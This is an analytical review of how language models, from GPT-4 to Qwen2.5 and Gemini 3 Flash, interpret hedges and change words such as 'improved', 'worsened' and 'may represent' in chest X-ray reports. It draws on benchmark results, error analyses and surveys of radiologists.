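| Wording | GPT-4's reading | Radiologists' usage |
|---|---|---|
| "Improvement" and "decrease" in an opacity | Opposite changes, in 2 of 5 runs | The same change |
| Lungs "hyperinflated" and "well-expanded" | The same meaning | Abnormally full of air; normal |
| Heart "mildly enlarged" and "top normal" | Neither supports nor contradicts the other | Contradictory |
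| "Unchanged" | Implies normal | As before, which may be abnormal |
| Normal lung vessels | Rule out oedema | Do not rule out oedema |
| Pleural effusion "nearly resolved" | Absent | A little fluid remains |
| Fluid that "did not accumulate acutely" | No effusion recognised | An effusion is present |

Some of these mistakes depend on medical facts, but careful reading alone would prevent others. "Nearly resolved" means the same in a radiology report as anywhere else, and a reader with no medical training would know that some of the effusion is left. Unfamiliar usage therefore probably doesn't explain why a model would read it as "resolved."

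"Improvement" and "decrease" are a better example of how general English misleads. A decrease in an opacity is an improvement, although in everyday use "improvement" sounds like a rise and "decrease" like a fall. When GPT-4 compared a "mild improvement" with a "mild decrease" in the same opacity, it correctly described the first as a positive change and the second as a reduction in opacity, but in two runs out of five it concluded that they were opposites. On other pairs with the same two words, it recognised both changes as positive.

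"Top normal" means at the upper limit of the normal range, and so still normal. GPT-4 classified the relation between a heart that was "mildly enlarged" and one that was "top normal in size" as undetermined, although the two descriptions contradict each other. Radiologists' usage of this term is settled, unlike their usage for haemorrhage. Wu and colleagues show an annotation in which a heart "at the upper range of normal" counts as normal and not enlarged. In *Compositional Zero-Shot Domain Transfer with Text-to-Text Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the GPT-4 study, "The cardiac silhouette is top normal" entails "The heart is not enlarged".

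### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model can get "hyperinflated" wrong because it does not know what the word means, or because it knows and does not use the meaning. Liu and colleagues checked which of these had happened. The original pair was "Lungs are hyperinflated but clear" and "Lungs are well-expanded and clear without focal consolidation concerning for pneumonia". GPT-4 called them paraphrases, on the grounds that both describe clear, expanded lungs. (The main text of the paper places this pair in MS-CXR-T and the appendix places it in the RadNLI similarity test. The appendix must be right, since the team counts no genuine mistakes in its final MS-CXR-T answers.)

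The team then cut the sentences down to "Lungs are hyperinflated" and "Lungs are well-expanded", and GPT-4 told them apart. It also explained the difference correctly when asked about the two terms directly. So GPT-4 knew the difference, but the longer sentences kept it from applying that knowledge. The team concludes that a model with such knowledge is not guaranteed to apply it in every context or with every prompt.

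This check is convincing, but it covers only one mistake. Shortening the sentences also made the question easier, because it left only the two differing words to compare, and a report never isolates them like that. The team reports no similar check for haemorrhage, so GPT-4 may have lacked the information that bleeding can cause consolidation, or may have had it and failed to use it. The second seems likelier, since GPT-4 passed radiology board-style examinations in studies the paper cites.

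Whether a model lacks the knowledge or just doesn't use it affects how to test and repair it. If it lacks the knowledge, someone has to add definitions to the prompt or train the model further. If it has the knowledge but doesn't use it, it will pass a quiz on definitions, and asking differently may be enough. Repeating the same question may not fix the problem, since majority voting removed the improvement-and-decrease mistake, but the "hyperinflated" mistake occurred in all five runs.

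### The gap on items that need radiology expertise

RadNLI is the only one of these tests that separates radiology knowledge from general reasoning. Fangyu Liu and colleagues judged whether a person could solve each of its 480 test items without medical expertise. They decided that 228 items did not require expertise and 177 did. They left the other 75 out of the comparison because they were too ambiguous to classify. An item that needs no expertise might pair "There is a small left pleural effusion" with "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax is seen". A reader can tell that these conflict without knowing what an effusion is.

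Liu and colleagues used this split to score three OpenAI models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

| Macro F1 | Expertise needed | With reasoning | No expertise needed | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 42.8 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 68.4 |
| ChatGPT | 31.5 | 65.6 | 52.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 93.1 | 93.5 |

With reasoning, GPT-4 scored 78.9 on the items that need expertise and 93.5 on the rest, a gap of almost 15 points. DoT5, a specialised model trained on a large amount of radiology text, scored 70.1 and 86.4, a gap of 16 points, so exposure to reports does not obviously remove the difference.

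Reasoning helped all three models more on the items that need expertise. GPT-4 gained 4.9 points on those items and 0.4 on the others. Writing out the steps adds no new facts, so the gain probably came from knowledge that GPT-4 already had but was not using. One printed example involves the same idea as the "hyperinflated" mistake. Without reasoning, GPT-4 answered that "The lungs are clear" entails "The lungs are well expanded". With reasoning, it wrote that lungs can be clear without being well expanded, and correctly answered neutral.

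The 15-point gap is less precise than it looks, because the two groups have different mixtures of answers. Fangyu Liu and colleagues report that a program that always answers neutral has a macro F1 of 29.0 on the items that need expertise and 20.0 on the others. Such a program's macro F1 is 2p / (3(1 + p)), where p is the share of neutral items, so about 77% of the expertise items are neutral, compared with about 43% of the rest. Only about 40 of the 177 expertise items are then entailments or contradictions, and because those 40 determine two-thirds of the macro score, a few mistakes among them could change the score by several points.

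The errors also have mixed causes. With reasoning and a majority vote over five runs, GPT-4 disagreed with the RadNLI labels on 45 items. Liu and colleagues attributed 18 of these to label noise and 14 to radiology knowledge. The other 13 were logical mistakes, in which GPT-4 judged whether the sentences were paraphrases rather than whether one entailed the other, or reversed the direction of the entailment. Nearly half of the 27 genuine mistakes therefore did not come from misreading how radiologists use words.

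At least one of the printed knowledge errors is also doubtful. The premise describes opacities in two places, one of them the left lower lobe, that "may represent atelectasis or infection". The hypothesis is "Minimal left basilar opacity suggests minor atelectasis". GPT-4 answered neutral because it wrongly thought these were different parts of the lung, when "left basilar" refers to the bottom of the left lung. But neutral still seems better than the key's answer, entailment, which is hard to defend. The opacity may be infection instead of atelectasis, and nothing in the premise makes it minimal.

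Even so, if all 14 of GPT-4's knowledge mistakes were on the 177 items that need expertise, it misapplied radiology knowledge on about 8% of those items, far more often than it made genuine mistakes on progression.

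## The view that the wording itself is ambiguous

On this view, the reports are partly at fault. If a radiologist and the doctor who ordered the X-ray disagree about what "may represent" means, the phrase has no single correct reading, so no model can read it correctly every time. The 2023 GPT-4 study fits this view fairly well, since in 20 of the model's 30 errors on the status test, the report described the disease only as a possibility. The view doesn't explain the misreading of "has cleared" or "nearly resolved", whose meanings are plain.

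### What doctors take a hedge to mean

Researchers have been asking doctors what hedging phrases mean for decades. In a 2000 survey, 11 clinicians marked on a line the probability they attached to each of 18 common expressions, and repeated the exercise on later occasions at least a week apart. The answers varied between clinicians, and the same clinician gave different answers on different occasions. A 2019 survey asked 142 radiologists at one teaching hospital which phrase they preferred for each of six levels of certainty. "May represent" was the most popular choice for intermediate likelihood, but only half chose it. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.217.

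The 2019 result is weaker evidence than it looks because it concerns which phrases radiologists choose, not which ones they understand. People can use different words for the same thing, such as "sofa" and "couch", and still understand each other.

Surveys of how doctors understand these phrases are more encouraging. In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues asked 54 radiologists to rate 26 terms on a five-point scale, from 1 (a probability under 10%) through 3 (about 50%) to 5 (over 90%). "May represent" averaged 3.07, with a standard deviation of only 0.46. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) tested 18 phrases on 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians at a military hospital. The two groups differed significantly on only one, "compatible with", which the radiologists took to be stronger. The researchers concluded,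 as quoted by Health Imaging, that "ordinary professional language has the potential to reliably communicate diagnostic certainty".

But comparing two groups' averages can hide disagreement within each group. At a cancer centre in São Paulo, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians to rank ten terms from least to most certain. The groups' average ranks were close (7.80 and 7.59 for "suggestive"), yet agreement on the ranking was poor, with a kappa of 0.10 to 0.35. Radiologists placed "possible" anywhere from second to ninth. Kappa is a harsh measure here, since swapping two neighbouring terms counts as two errors. Still, a doctor reads a report by one radiologist, whose use of a term may be far from the group's average.

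The clinicians in the 2000 survey agreed most about words near the ends of the scale, such as "absent", "excludes" and "definite", along with "unlikely" and "probable". Some of GPT-4's answers have little support in any survey, even for words in the middle of the scale. Lakhani's radiologists put "could represent" at 2.95, or about 50%, so GPT-4 was wrong to read "could be due to infection" as no pneumonia. They put "not excluded" at 1.56, between under 10% and 25%. That favours the answer key over GPT-4 on the trace effusions that were "difficult to exclude", although "not excluded" also had the widest spread of any term.

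In ordinary English, "consistent with" means only that nothing contradicts the diagnosis, and researchers' word lists count it as a hedge. But the 2019 radiologists preferred it over any other phrase for expressing complete certainty, and Lakhani's radiologists gave it 4.60. A labeller that marks "consistent with pneumonia" as uncertain is using the ordinary meaning, but most radiologists would say it had misread them.

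Disagreement over wording is wider between radiologists and other readers. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee, in *Radiology Reports*, compared 33 radiologists with 67 other people and found discrepancies on 10 of 36 items, including "no apparent", "none detected" and "probable". In *Interpretive differences between patients and radiologists regarding the diagnostic confidence* (2017), radiologists rated "diagnostic for metastatic disease" as the most certain phrase on the list, while patients ranked it third.

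### Who hedges, and why

Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, searched the impressions of 642,569 reports by 171 radiologists at one academic centre and found at least one hedge in 33.8%. Rates for individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%, and years of experience did not explain the difference. The chest section had the highest rate of any section, 55.0%, but the hospital's general service read the radiographs, so its rate of 29.5% is probably the better guide to chest X-rays.

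To check their program, Callen and colleagues asked two radiologists whether each impression expressed uncertainty. The radiologists agreed on 84% of the 452 impressions they both read (a kappa of 0.67), which the team found reassuring because the instructions were deliberately vague. But the radiologists still disagreed on about one impression in six, even though they only had to judge whether it expressed uncertainty, not how much.

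Some hedges don't express a probability. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news among the reasons for hedging, alongside real doubt. In *Radiology reporting*, a radiologist concedes that "Almost all of us step back from commitment in our reports on occasion", and counts "no evidence of" and "no definite" among the phrases that weaken a report. Labellers treat "no evidence of" as a plain negation, which is probably right because it is the standard way of saying that a finding is absent. But a model has no way to tell whether the radiologist means "absent" or is being careful.

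### A fixed vocabulary

One remedy is to agree on a few terms and define them. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a lexicon they developed in 2009 at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The hospital prints it in every report so that readers can check the definitions. Lakhani and colleagues used a similar scale in their survey, so the lexicon's definitions can be compared with what radiologists elsewhere take the same words to mean.

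| Term | Panicek and Hricak | Average score, Lakhani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | over 90% | 4.60 (between about 75% and over 90%) |
| "Probable", "probably" | about 75% | 3.70 (a little under 75%) |
| "Possible", "possibly" | about 50% | 2.77 (a little under 50%) |
| "Less likely" | about 25% | not asked |
| "Unlikely" | under 10% | 1.84 (nearly 25%) |

Radiologists' usage matches the lexicon well except for "unlikely", which they use more loosely. Doctors seem willing to accept such a lexicon. In São Paulo, 86% of referring physicians and 68% of radiologists backed one outright, and two of 106 people opposed it. Introducing one takes time, though. Memorial Sloan Kettering phased its lexicon in over five years, according to da Silva and colleagues. A lexicon also can't change the hundreds of thousands of old reports that researchers draw on for tests and training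 data.

A lexicon defines what a word should mean, but it can't make radiologists right as often as the word implies. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, using 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital. Each pair covered a chest X-ray and a matching CT scan, which served as the truth because it shows more detail. A radiologist is well calibrated if, for example, pneumonia turns up in 30% of the patients for whom the report implies a 30% chance. The study represented each phrase as a spread of probabilities taken from a survey, because readers understand "likely" as a range.

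The radiologists were generally underconfident when they wrote words like "possibly" and overconfident when they wrote "likely". They were too cautious about atelectasis and too sure about infection, and one favoured "may" while another favoured "likely". For oedema, the method's advice was to replace some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". So even if every reader agreed that "likely" means 75%, the share of patients with a "likely" disease who actually had it would depend on the disease and on who wrote the report.

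In this study, a language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the findings and hedges from both sets of reports. It did slightly worse on the CT reports, which served as the ground truth, so some of the measured miscalibration may come from the model's extraction errors.

### Ranking 42 hedges

Because surveys had produced such inconsistent ratings, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, looked for a way to quantify hedges without asking experts to rate each phrase. They started from Lunguage, a set of 1,473 annotated MIMIC-CXR reports with 14,049 findings, 2,066 of them hedged. A language model (Gemini) extracted the words that made each finding uncertain, and the team kept the 42 phrases extracted at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 uses), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).

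Next, four language models compared the phrases in pairs. Each model saw two real sentences with the name of the finding masked and chose the one in which the finding was more certainly present. Each model compared all 861 possible pairs ten times, for a total of 34,440 comparisons. The team fed the results to TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates video-game players from their wins and losses. A phrase's rating, μ, goes up when it beats another phrase, and goes up more if the win was unexpected. "Most likely" had the highest rating, 43.44, and "less likely" had the lowest, 7.07.

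A logistic curve then turns the rating into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

For "most likely", the exponent is −0.089 × (43.44 − 24.89) = −1.65, and p = 1 / (1 + 0.192) = 0.84. A phrase with a rating of 24.89 gets a probability of 0.5. The two constants, 0.089 and 24.89, come from the judgments of two radiologists, who read ten sentences containing each of the extreme phrases and gave average probabilities of 0.839 and 0.170. The probabilities at the ends of the scale therefore still depend on expert ratings, and the shape of the curve determines the rest.

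In the last step, each of the 2,066 hedged sentences was compared individually with the ranked phrases, so "probably pneumonia given patient history" could get a different probability from "probably pneumonia".

The results cast doubt on the common rule of counting uncertain findings as present, which is used in the status test on which GPT-4 did so well. Radiologists hedged 48.7% of the mentions of pneumonia in these reports, compared with 1.2% for pneumothorax, and the hedged pneumonias had an average probability of 0.42. By this ranking, the rule labels as present a group of pneumonias that are, on average, more likely absent than present. Precision was also lower under this rule in brain scan reports, where Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, scored the same program twice for stroke. Its precision was 80% when only "present"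 counted and 71% when "uncertain" counted as well.

### Does agreement on the order settle it?

Rabaey and colleagues checked the ranking against the judgments of six doctors: two radiologists, an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners. Each doctor saw the same 50 pairs of phrases, with example sentences, and chose the more certain phrase in each pair. Individual doctors matched the ranking on 66% to 86% of the pairs, and the average was 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rabaey and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 for the doctors' agreement with one another, which is substantial by the usual convention.

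The doctors' kappa of 0.72 seems to count against the claim that hedges are ambiguous, but it may be too high. The same paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.860 for the four language models, which can't be right because they agreed on about 86.5% of comparisons. With two options, chance alone produces agreement at least half the time, so kappa can be at most (0.865 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.73. The 0.860 looks like the raw share of agreement, uncorrected for chance. If the same error affected the doctors' figure, their true kappa is about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement.

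Even if the 0.72 is real, it is weaker evidence than it seems. The 50 pairs were drawn at random from 42 phrases, so many probably matched a strong phrase with a weak one. Doctors can also agree on the order of phrases but disagree about how much certainty each one conveys. Two doctors can both rank "likely" above "may represent", while one starts antibiotics at "may represent" and the other waits for "likely". A labeller has the same difficulty, because it has to draw a line between present and absent, and the ranking does not determine where.

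Six doctors from four specialties mostly ranked the phrases in the same order. This rules out the strongest version of the ambiguity claim, that a hedge means whatever the reader likes, so a model that gets the order badly wrong has made a mistake.

### Findings left unsaid

A report can also be unclear because of what it leaves out. A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not add that the heart is enlarged, since a colleague would assume it. A labeller then leaves the entry for an enlarged heart blank because the report doesn't mention one. If a researcher treats the blank as "absent", a classifier is trained on an image of an enlarged heart labelled as normal.

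Rabaey and colleagues call this implicit uncertainty, and they address it by adding the unstated findings. Radiologists, an oncologist and an AI researcher worked out which findings usually accompany each of 14 common diagnoses, keeping only those they judged to be present more than 80% of the time. A program then adds those findings whenever a report affirms the diagnosis. This added 4,761 findings to those the reports had stated, an increase of a third. The program adds nothing when a report denies a diagnosis, because "no pneumonia" does not imply "no opacity", which could also be caused by collapse or fluid.

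A third is a lot to leave unsaid if the additions are right, but some will be wrong. The program gives every added finding the same probability as the diagnosis it came from, which the team admits is a simplification. The additions can also chain, from heart failure to oedema to consolidation to opacity. If each link holds only 80% of the time, and nothing else in the patient makes opacity likelier, the whole chain holds about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In 107 cases, the program added a finding that the report had expressly ruled out, or the reverse. In one, it added an oedema that had resolved, because the report still mentioned heart failure. The team resolved these conflicts in favour of the report, but this only catches errors when the radiologist mentioned the finding.

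When a report doesn't mention a finding, marking it absent misses findings that any colleague of the radiologist would have inferred, and inferring it adds some that the patient doesn't have. The accurate label is "not mentioned".

### Where two sets of rules part company

Rule-based labellers offer a rough check on how often wording causes trouble, because they apply their rules the same way every time. *Modeling disagreement in automatic data labeling for semi-supervised learning* (Liu, Seedat and Ive, 2024) compared the CheXpert and NegBio labellers on 65,833 MIMIC-CXR reports that mention oedema. The two labellers disagreed on 2,351 reports, about 4%. CheXpert, which the team treated as the primary labeller, marked 1,317 of those (56%) as uncertain.

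CheXpert and NegBio disagreed on 10% of the reports that CheXpert labelled uncertain, but on only 2% of those it labelled positive or negative. In the team's test sample of disagreements, CheXpert's most common label was "uncertain" and NegBio's was "negative", so the typical disagreement was over whether to label a doubtful oedema as uncertain or absent.

CheXpert grew out of NegBio and shares much of its logic, so their 4% disagreement rate is probably lower than that of two independent programs. A disagreement can also come from a bug. The programs look up disease names differently, and some of the 2,351 reports may be clear to a person.

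### Hedged and worsening at once

Hedges and change words often occur together. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries as they talked through chest X-rays, and transcribed 103,592 of these commentaries. Hedges appeared in 76.7% of the commentaries that described something as worse, 67.6% of those that described an improvement and 63.7% of those that described something as stable, but in only 43.3% of those with no reference to time.

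These are spoken thoughts, and people hedge more freely aloud than in a signed report. The hedge could also be anywhere in a commentary of typically 117 words, and need not concern the change. The findings that worsened most often were pleural effusion, oedema and lung opacity, and radiologists hedged about 75% of the time on each of them overall. Poor image quality made a much bigger difference to hedging than worsening did (84.1% for poor images against 44.2% for good ones), and deteriorating patients are probably harder to X-ray well. A model still has to interpret wording such as "Possibly increased opacity, which may reflect worsening oedema", which expresses doubt about both the change and its cause, and a progression label can't record either doubt.

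The recordings also provide some evidence that hedges reflect real doubt. Independent readers agreed closely on pneumothorax (a kappa of 0.92), which they hedged least, and poorly on pneumonia (0.30), which they hedged most. Pleural effusion was an exception, as readers agreed closely on it but still hedged often. For any single image, hedging was a poor guide to whether the reader would agree with the original report. In 54.3% of cases, readers either were confident and agreed with the report or hedged and disagreed with it, which is barely better than a coin toss. However, the original report was itself only one radiologist's opinion.

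### Acting on a hedged report

Doctors order CT scans, start treatment or wait on the basis of these reports every day, even though "may represent" has no settled definition. A Harvard radiology professor quoted in MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* says that stated certainty "influences significant management decisions", which is a reason to preserve it. A model can repeat the radiologist's own phrase without resolving the doubt, and the doctor is then no worse off than before.

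This reply works well when the output is text for a doctor. Ambiguity about how strong a hedge is does not justify dropping it. The model must still notice the hedge and keep it, and how well models do that when they rewrite a report is a separate question.

The reply works less well for labelling, where a program has to produce a category or a number. A probability of 0.46 keeps more information than "present", but the radiologist did not have that number in mind, and the second decimal place is an artefact of the curve. Liu, Seedat and Ive suggest sending uncertain cases to a person instead. In their data, CheXpert marked 13,098 of the 65,833 oedema reports as uncertain, so a person would have to read about one report in five.

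## Do newer models still misread worsening and improvement?

The three views imply different patterns of mistakes on change words. If the problem is nearly solved, models newer than GPT-4 should make fewer mistakes, and most of the apparent mistakes that remain should be errors in the answer key. If models do not reliably apply radiologists' usage, mistakes should cluster on shorthand such as "residual", and explaining the conventions in the prompt should help. If the wording is ambiguous, mistakes should cluster on sentences that do not settle the answer, and a better model should improve little on those sentences unless it guesses well.

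The most detailed evidence is the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who also sorted their main model's errors by cause.

### Five open models on 1,975 sentences

The team needed a tool to label the changes in any report so that it could grade programs that write X-ray reports. The tool splits a report into sentences and asks a language model whether each sentence compares the image with an earlier one. If it does, the model picks the finding from a list of 50 and labels it as improved, no change or worsened. It can also answer "unmentioned".

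The prompts include some of radiology's conventions. The prompt for spotting comparisons lists eight cue words, including "remain", "still" and "again", and gives three worked examples. In the labelling prompt, "resolved" counts as improved and a new finding usually counts as worsened. "Increased" can also count as improved, as when a patient's low lung volumes increase.

The 1,975 test sentences come from 500 Chest ImaGenome reports. Doctors had labelled the sentences that describe a change, and the team added others that do not. About a third of the sentences (653, by one model's count) compare the image with an earlier one. The baseline is the dataset's rule-based silver labels. All scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

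| Model | Spotting comparisons | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based silver labels | 82.7 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.2 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| MedResearcher-R1 32B | 90.5 | 84.6 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.0 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 76.2 |

Four of the five models did worst on "worsened", while MedGemma did worst on "improved". Qwen2.5-32B beat the old rules by 10.5 points on improvement but did no better on worsening. Only MedGemma's gain on worsening, 7.1 points, was statistically significant. The test has few examples of worsening, so the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 66.5 to 77.6 for Qwen2.5-32B.

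Worsening may be harder because radiologists have more ways to describe it. A finding can be larger, denser, new or "developing", and a model has to recognise all of these as worsening.

These scores are far below the 96% to 99% that GPT-4 reached on MS-CXR-T, but the results can't be compared directly because GPT-4 read whole reports instead of single sentences and was tested on only five findings.

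Some errors occur because the model doesn't detect that a sentence compares images, so it never labels the change. When the team scored Qwen2.5-32B only on sentences that do compare images, its F1 over the three categories rose from 83.2 to 86.4. The sentences it missed include "Resolution of mild interstitial pulmonary edema" and "Widespread parenchymal opacities appear to be progressed", both of which state the change explicitly. It also missed "No larger pleural effusions", even though the team's prompt includes that exact sentence as a worked example with the correct answer.

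### The 77 progression errors

The team then sorted the 77 sentences that Qwen2.5-32B gave the wrong progression label. The last column shows which view each kind of error best supports.

| Kind of error | Sentences | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent reference labels | 48 | Ambiguous wording, or a faulty test |
| Wrong reference label | 1 | Nearly solved |
| Missed a change that the radiologist hedged | 8 | Ambiguous wording, in part |
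| Missed an implicit cue such as "residual" | 7 | Radiology's own usage |
| Did not count a new finding as worsening | 7 | Radiology's own usage |
| Did not carry a severity word to a neighbouring finding | 4 | Radiology's own usage, weakly |
| Improvement and worsening in one sentence, labelled "no change" | 1 | None; no label fits |
| Hallucination | 1 | None; the finding list was at fault |

The team classed 48 cases, 62% of the total, as inconsistent because similar wording had received different reference labels. The annotators had the patient's earlier report, while the model was given only one sentence, so the annotators could label the same words differently for different patients. In 39 of the 48 cases, the problem was an unclear cue such as "also", "developing" or "increased".

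One of these sentences reads "the lung volumes have increased", which could describe either improvement or worsening. The reference label is "improved", because the patient's lungs had been underfilled. Qwen2.5-32B interpreted the sentence as describing emphysema, a disease that overinflates the lungs, and answered "worsened".

Supporters of the view that the problem is nearly solved can fairly say that the model was not to blame for such cases. The labels may still be right, though, because the annotators had information that the model lacked. The ambiguity comes from taking the sentence out of its report. Including the earlier report in the prompt might remove much of it, and the team suggests this as a next step.

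One reference label was clearly wrong. A consolidation had "developed" between two dates, and Qwen2.5-32B correctly answered "worsened", but the reference label was "no change". It is also unfair to count the hallucination as a model error. The annotators had labelled the sentence "The pre-existing distention of the stomach is no longer present" as "abnormal", but the team had removed that label from the list of findings. The model picked low lung volumes instead and then answered, reasonably, that the sentence did not mention them.

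That leaves 27 true errors. The seven errors on new findings are the best evidence that models do not reliably apply radiology's conventions, because the prompt included the rule and Qwen2.5-32B still broke it. (One sentence in the paper describes these errors the other way round, as new findings wrongly called worsening, but its methods section and error chart match the description here.) The "residual" errors are further evidence. For "Minimal residual subcutaneous gas along the right lateral chest wall", the reference label is improved, because "residual" implies that there used to be more gas under the skin, but the model answered no change. The four severity errors are weaker evidence, since working out which findings an adjective applies to is an ordinary reading skill.

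The eight hedged changes are harder to classify because Chest ImaGenome's annotators counted a probable finding as true, but the prompt did not mention this rule. A model that reads "may have increased" as no change still loses information the radiologist meant to convey, but none of the four permitted answers expresses a possible change.

Hedged changes are also hard to separate from inconsistent labels. In one sentence, the radiologist could not exclude a "slight increase" in the fullness of the lung's vessels. Qwen2.5-32B answered no change, and the team counted the error as an inconsistent label, although it looks just like a missed hedge. So the true number of missed hedges is probably higher than eight.

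Wang and colleagues' 27 true errors are about 4% of the 653 sentences that contain a comparison. They report the rate as 1.3% and call it acceptable, but they divide by the whole dataset. Two-thirds of its sentences contain no comparison, so there was no change in them to misread.

The team's reassurance makes sense for ranking report-writing programs, because the same model labels the radiologist's report and the program's report and treats an unclear phrase the same way in both. It is less comforting for a hospital looking for patients who are getting worse. The team notes that Qwen2.5-32B tends to answer "no change" when a sentence is unclear, and errors in the same direction do not cancel out. In 2023, GPT-4 defaulted to "stable" when it had no option for a finding that was not mentioned. Qwen2.5-32B had that option and still tended to answer "no change".

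The scores by finding also give the ambiguity view some support. Qwen2.5-32B reached an F1 of 91.8 on changes in pleural effusion and 90.0 on pneumothorax, but only 63.9 on pneumonia, which radiologists hedge far more often than pneumothorax. The team cautions that the errors follow the change words more closely than the findings, and some groups are small. The pneumothorax score is based on 20 cases.

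### A stronger model

Qwen2.5 dates from September 2024, so its errors may say little about current models. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ran the same test on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which did much better:

| F1 | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based silver labels | 82.1 | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.0 | 87.1 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.7 | 92.8 | 87.3 |

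Scores on worsening went from 27.8 points below perfect to 12.7 points below. This is the study's best evidence for the view that the problem is nearly solved, because only the model changed. Worsening was still the weakest category.

The team has a reservation about the gain because, on the sentences with inconsistent labels, Gemini 3 Flash often drew on experience to infer things that the text does not state. If a radiologist mentions a "developing infiltrate", a well-informed guess is that the infiltrate is new. The annotators, who could check the earlier report, will often have labelled it that way, so the guess is scored as correct. Such guesses may be useful, but someone using the labels can't tell which changes the radiologist reported and which the model inferred. The paper doesn't count these inferences, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gain on worsening came from better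 reading.

### How far "no change" gets a program

The team did not use Gemini 3 Flash for its main work, partly because of limits on daily requests and the privacy of patient data. It chose Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 2 seconds per sentence, compared with 32 for MedGemma, but was the second weakest of the five models on worsening. The team used it to label 95,169 follow-up reports from MIMIC-CXR. The reports that contain a comparison make up a new dataset, L-MIMIC.

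In L-MIMIC, 59% of the labels are no change, 10% are improved and 11% are worsened. Most of the rest concern tubes and other devices that have moved. Leaving those out, a program that answered "no change" every time would be right on

59 / (59 + 10 + 11) = 74%

of the labels without reading a word. Out of 1,000 findings, it would miss about 125 improvements and 138 worsenings, which is all of them. Its F1 would be 0.85 for no change and 0 for each of the other two, so its macro F1 would be only 0.28. Accuracy on a test like this says very little, and so does a good score on "no change".

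The real share of changes is probably somewhat higher than these figures, because they come from Qwen2.5-32B, which leans towards no change. In the 500-report test set, the split is 59% no change, 14% improved and 20% worsened. The team describes the two distributions as highly similar, yet worsening is almost twice as common in the test set. When a category is rarer, false alarms at the same rate make up more of a program's positive answers, so precision falls. So the F1 of 72.2 on worsening may well be lower across L-MIMIC as a whole.

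### Change words defined in the prompt

Other 2026 projects also define change words in their prompts. For *CheXTemporal*, the team had MedGemma read a patient's earlier and current reports together and assign one of five labels to each finding. Maeng, Kang and Suk (2026), in *STRIVE*, a paper on writing reports automatically, used Google's Gemma-4-31B to list every change that a report states. The rules differ:

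| Wording in the report | Wang and colleagues | *CheXTemporal* | Maeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new finding | worsened | new | new |
| "Resolved" | improved | resolved | resolved, as are "cleared" and "no longer seen" |
| "Persistent" | no rule | stable | stable |
| "Again seen" or "redemonstrated" | no rule for the label | stable | stable |
| "No new ..." | no rule | a comparison, label not specified | stable |
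| A change the radiologist is unsure of | no rule | no rule | no rule |

Definitions like these directly address the usage problem. One of the prompts now defines "cleared", the word in the haemorrhage sentence that GPT-4 misread in 2023. But a definition can be wrong. Labelling "no new effusion" as stable confuses an absent finding with an unchanged one. The annotation rules in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* make the same mistake by labelling haemorrhage as stable when a report says "no evidence of interval intracranial hemorrhage", even though the patient may never have had one.

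None of the three prompts has a rule for changes that the radiologist hedges, and these changes made up the largest group of Qwen2.5-32B's true errors.

The little direct evidence on whether definitions help is mixed. Wang and colleagues varied the number of cue words in the prompt for spotting comparisons. Qwen2.5-32B's F1 was 80.1 with no cue words, 76.6 with four, 91.8 with eight and 89.4 with twelve. The drop at four suggests that the model is sensitive to which words are on the list. Adding worked examples could also hurt. F1 fell from 91.8 to 88.4 when the team went from three examples to five, and one of the two new examples wrongly marked "Lower lung volumes seen on the current exam" as not a comparison. For the labelling step, adding up to four worked examples changed F1 by at most 0.2 points, so examples did not fix the errors on new findings.

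*CheXTemporal* gives a better idea of the errors that remain when a prompt defines the change words. Three team members checked MedGemma's labels on 165 pairs of reports and found every progression label correct. But when Qwen3-32B independently labelled the same 281,836 findings as MedGemma, the two models agreed on only 80.1%, so at least one of them was wrong on the rest. The checkers probably found no errors because they were judging existing labels and accepted any they could defend.

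In 73.8% of the disagreements, one model chose "stable" and the other chose some kind of change. The models gave opposite directions, one better and one worse, for only 1.7% of all findings. So current models seldom confuse improvement with worsening, but they often differ on whether a small difference counts as a change.

Radiologists who compared the X-rays themselves disagreed in the same way. They agreed exactly on 54.8% of 305 cases, 78% of their disagreements were between "stable" and a change, and they gave opposite directions of change in 11 cases. These figures come from reading images rather than reports, but they suggest that radiologists have no agreed threshold for calling a finding changed. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* also says that people label change without standard criteria, and that "stable" and borderline cases are affected most.

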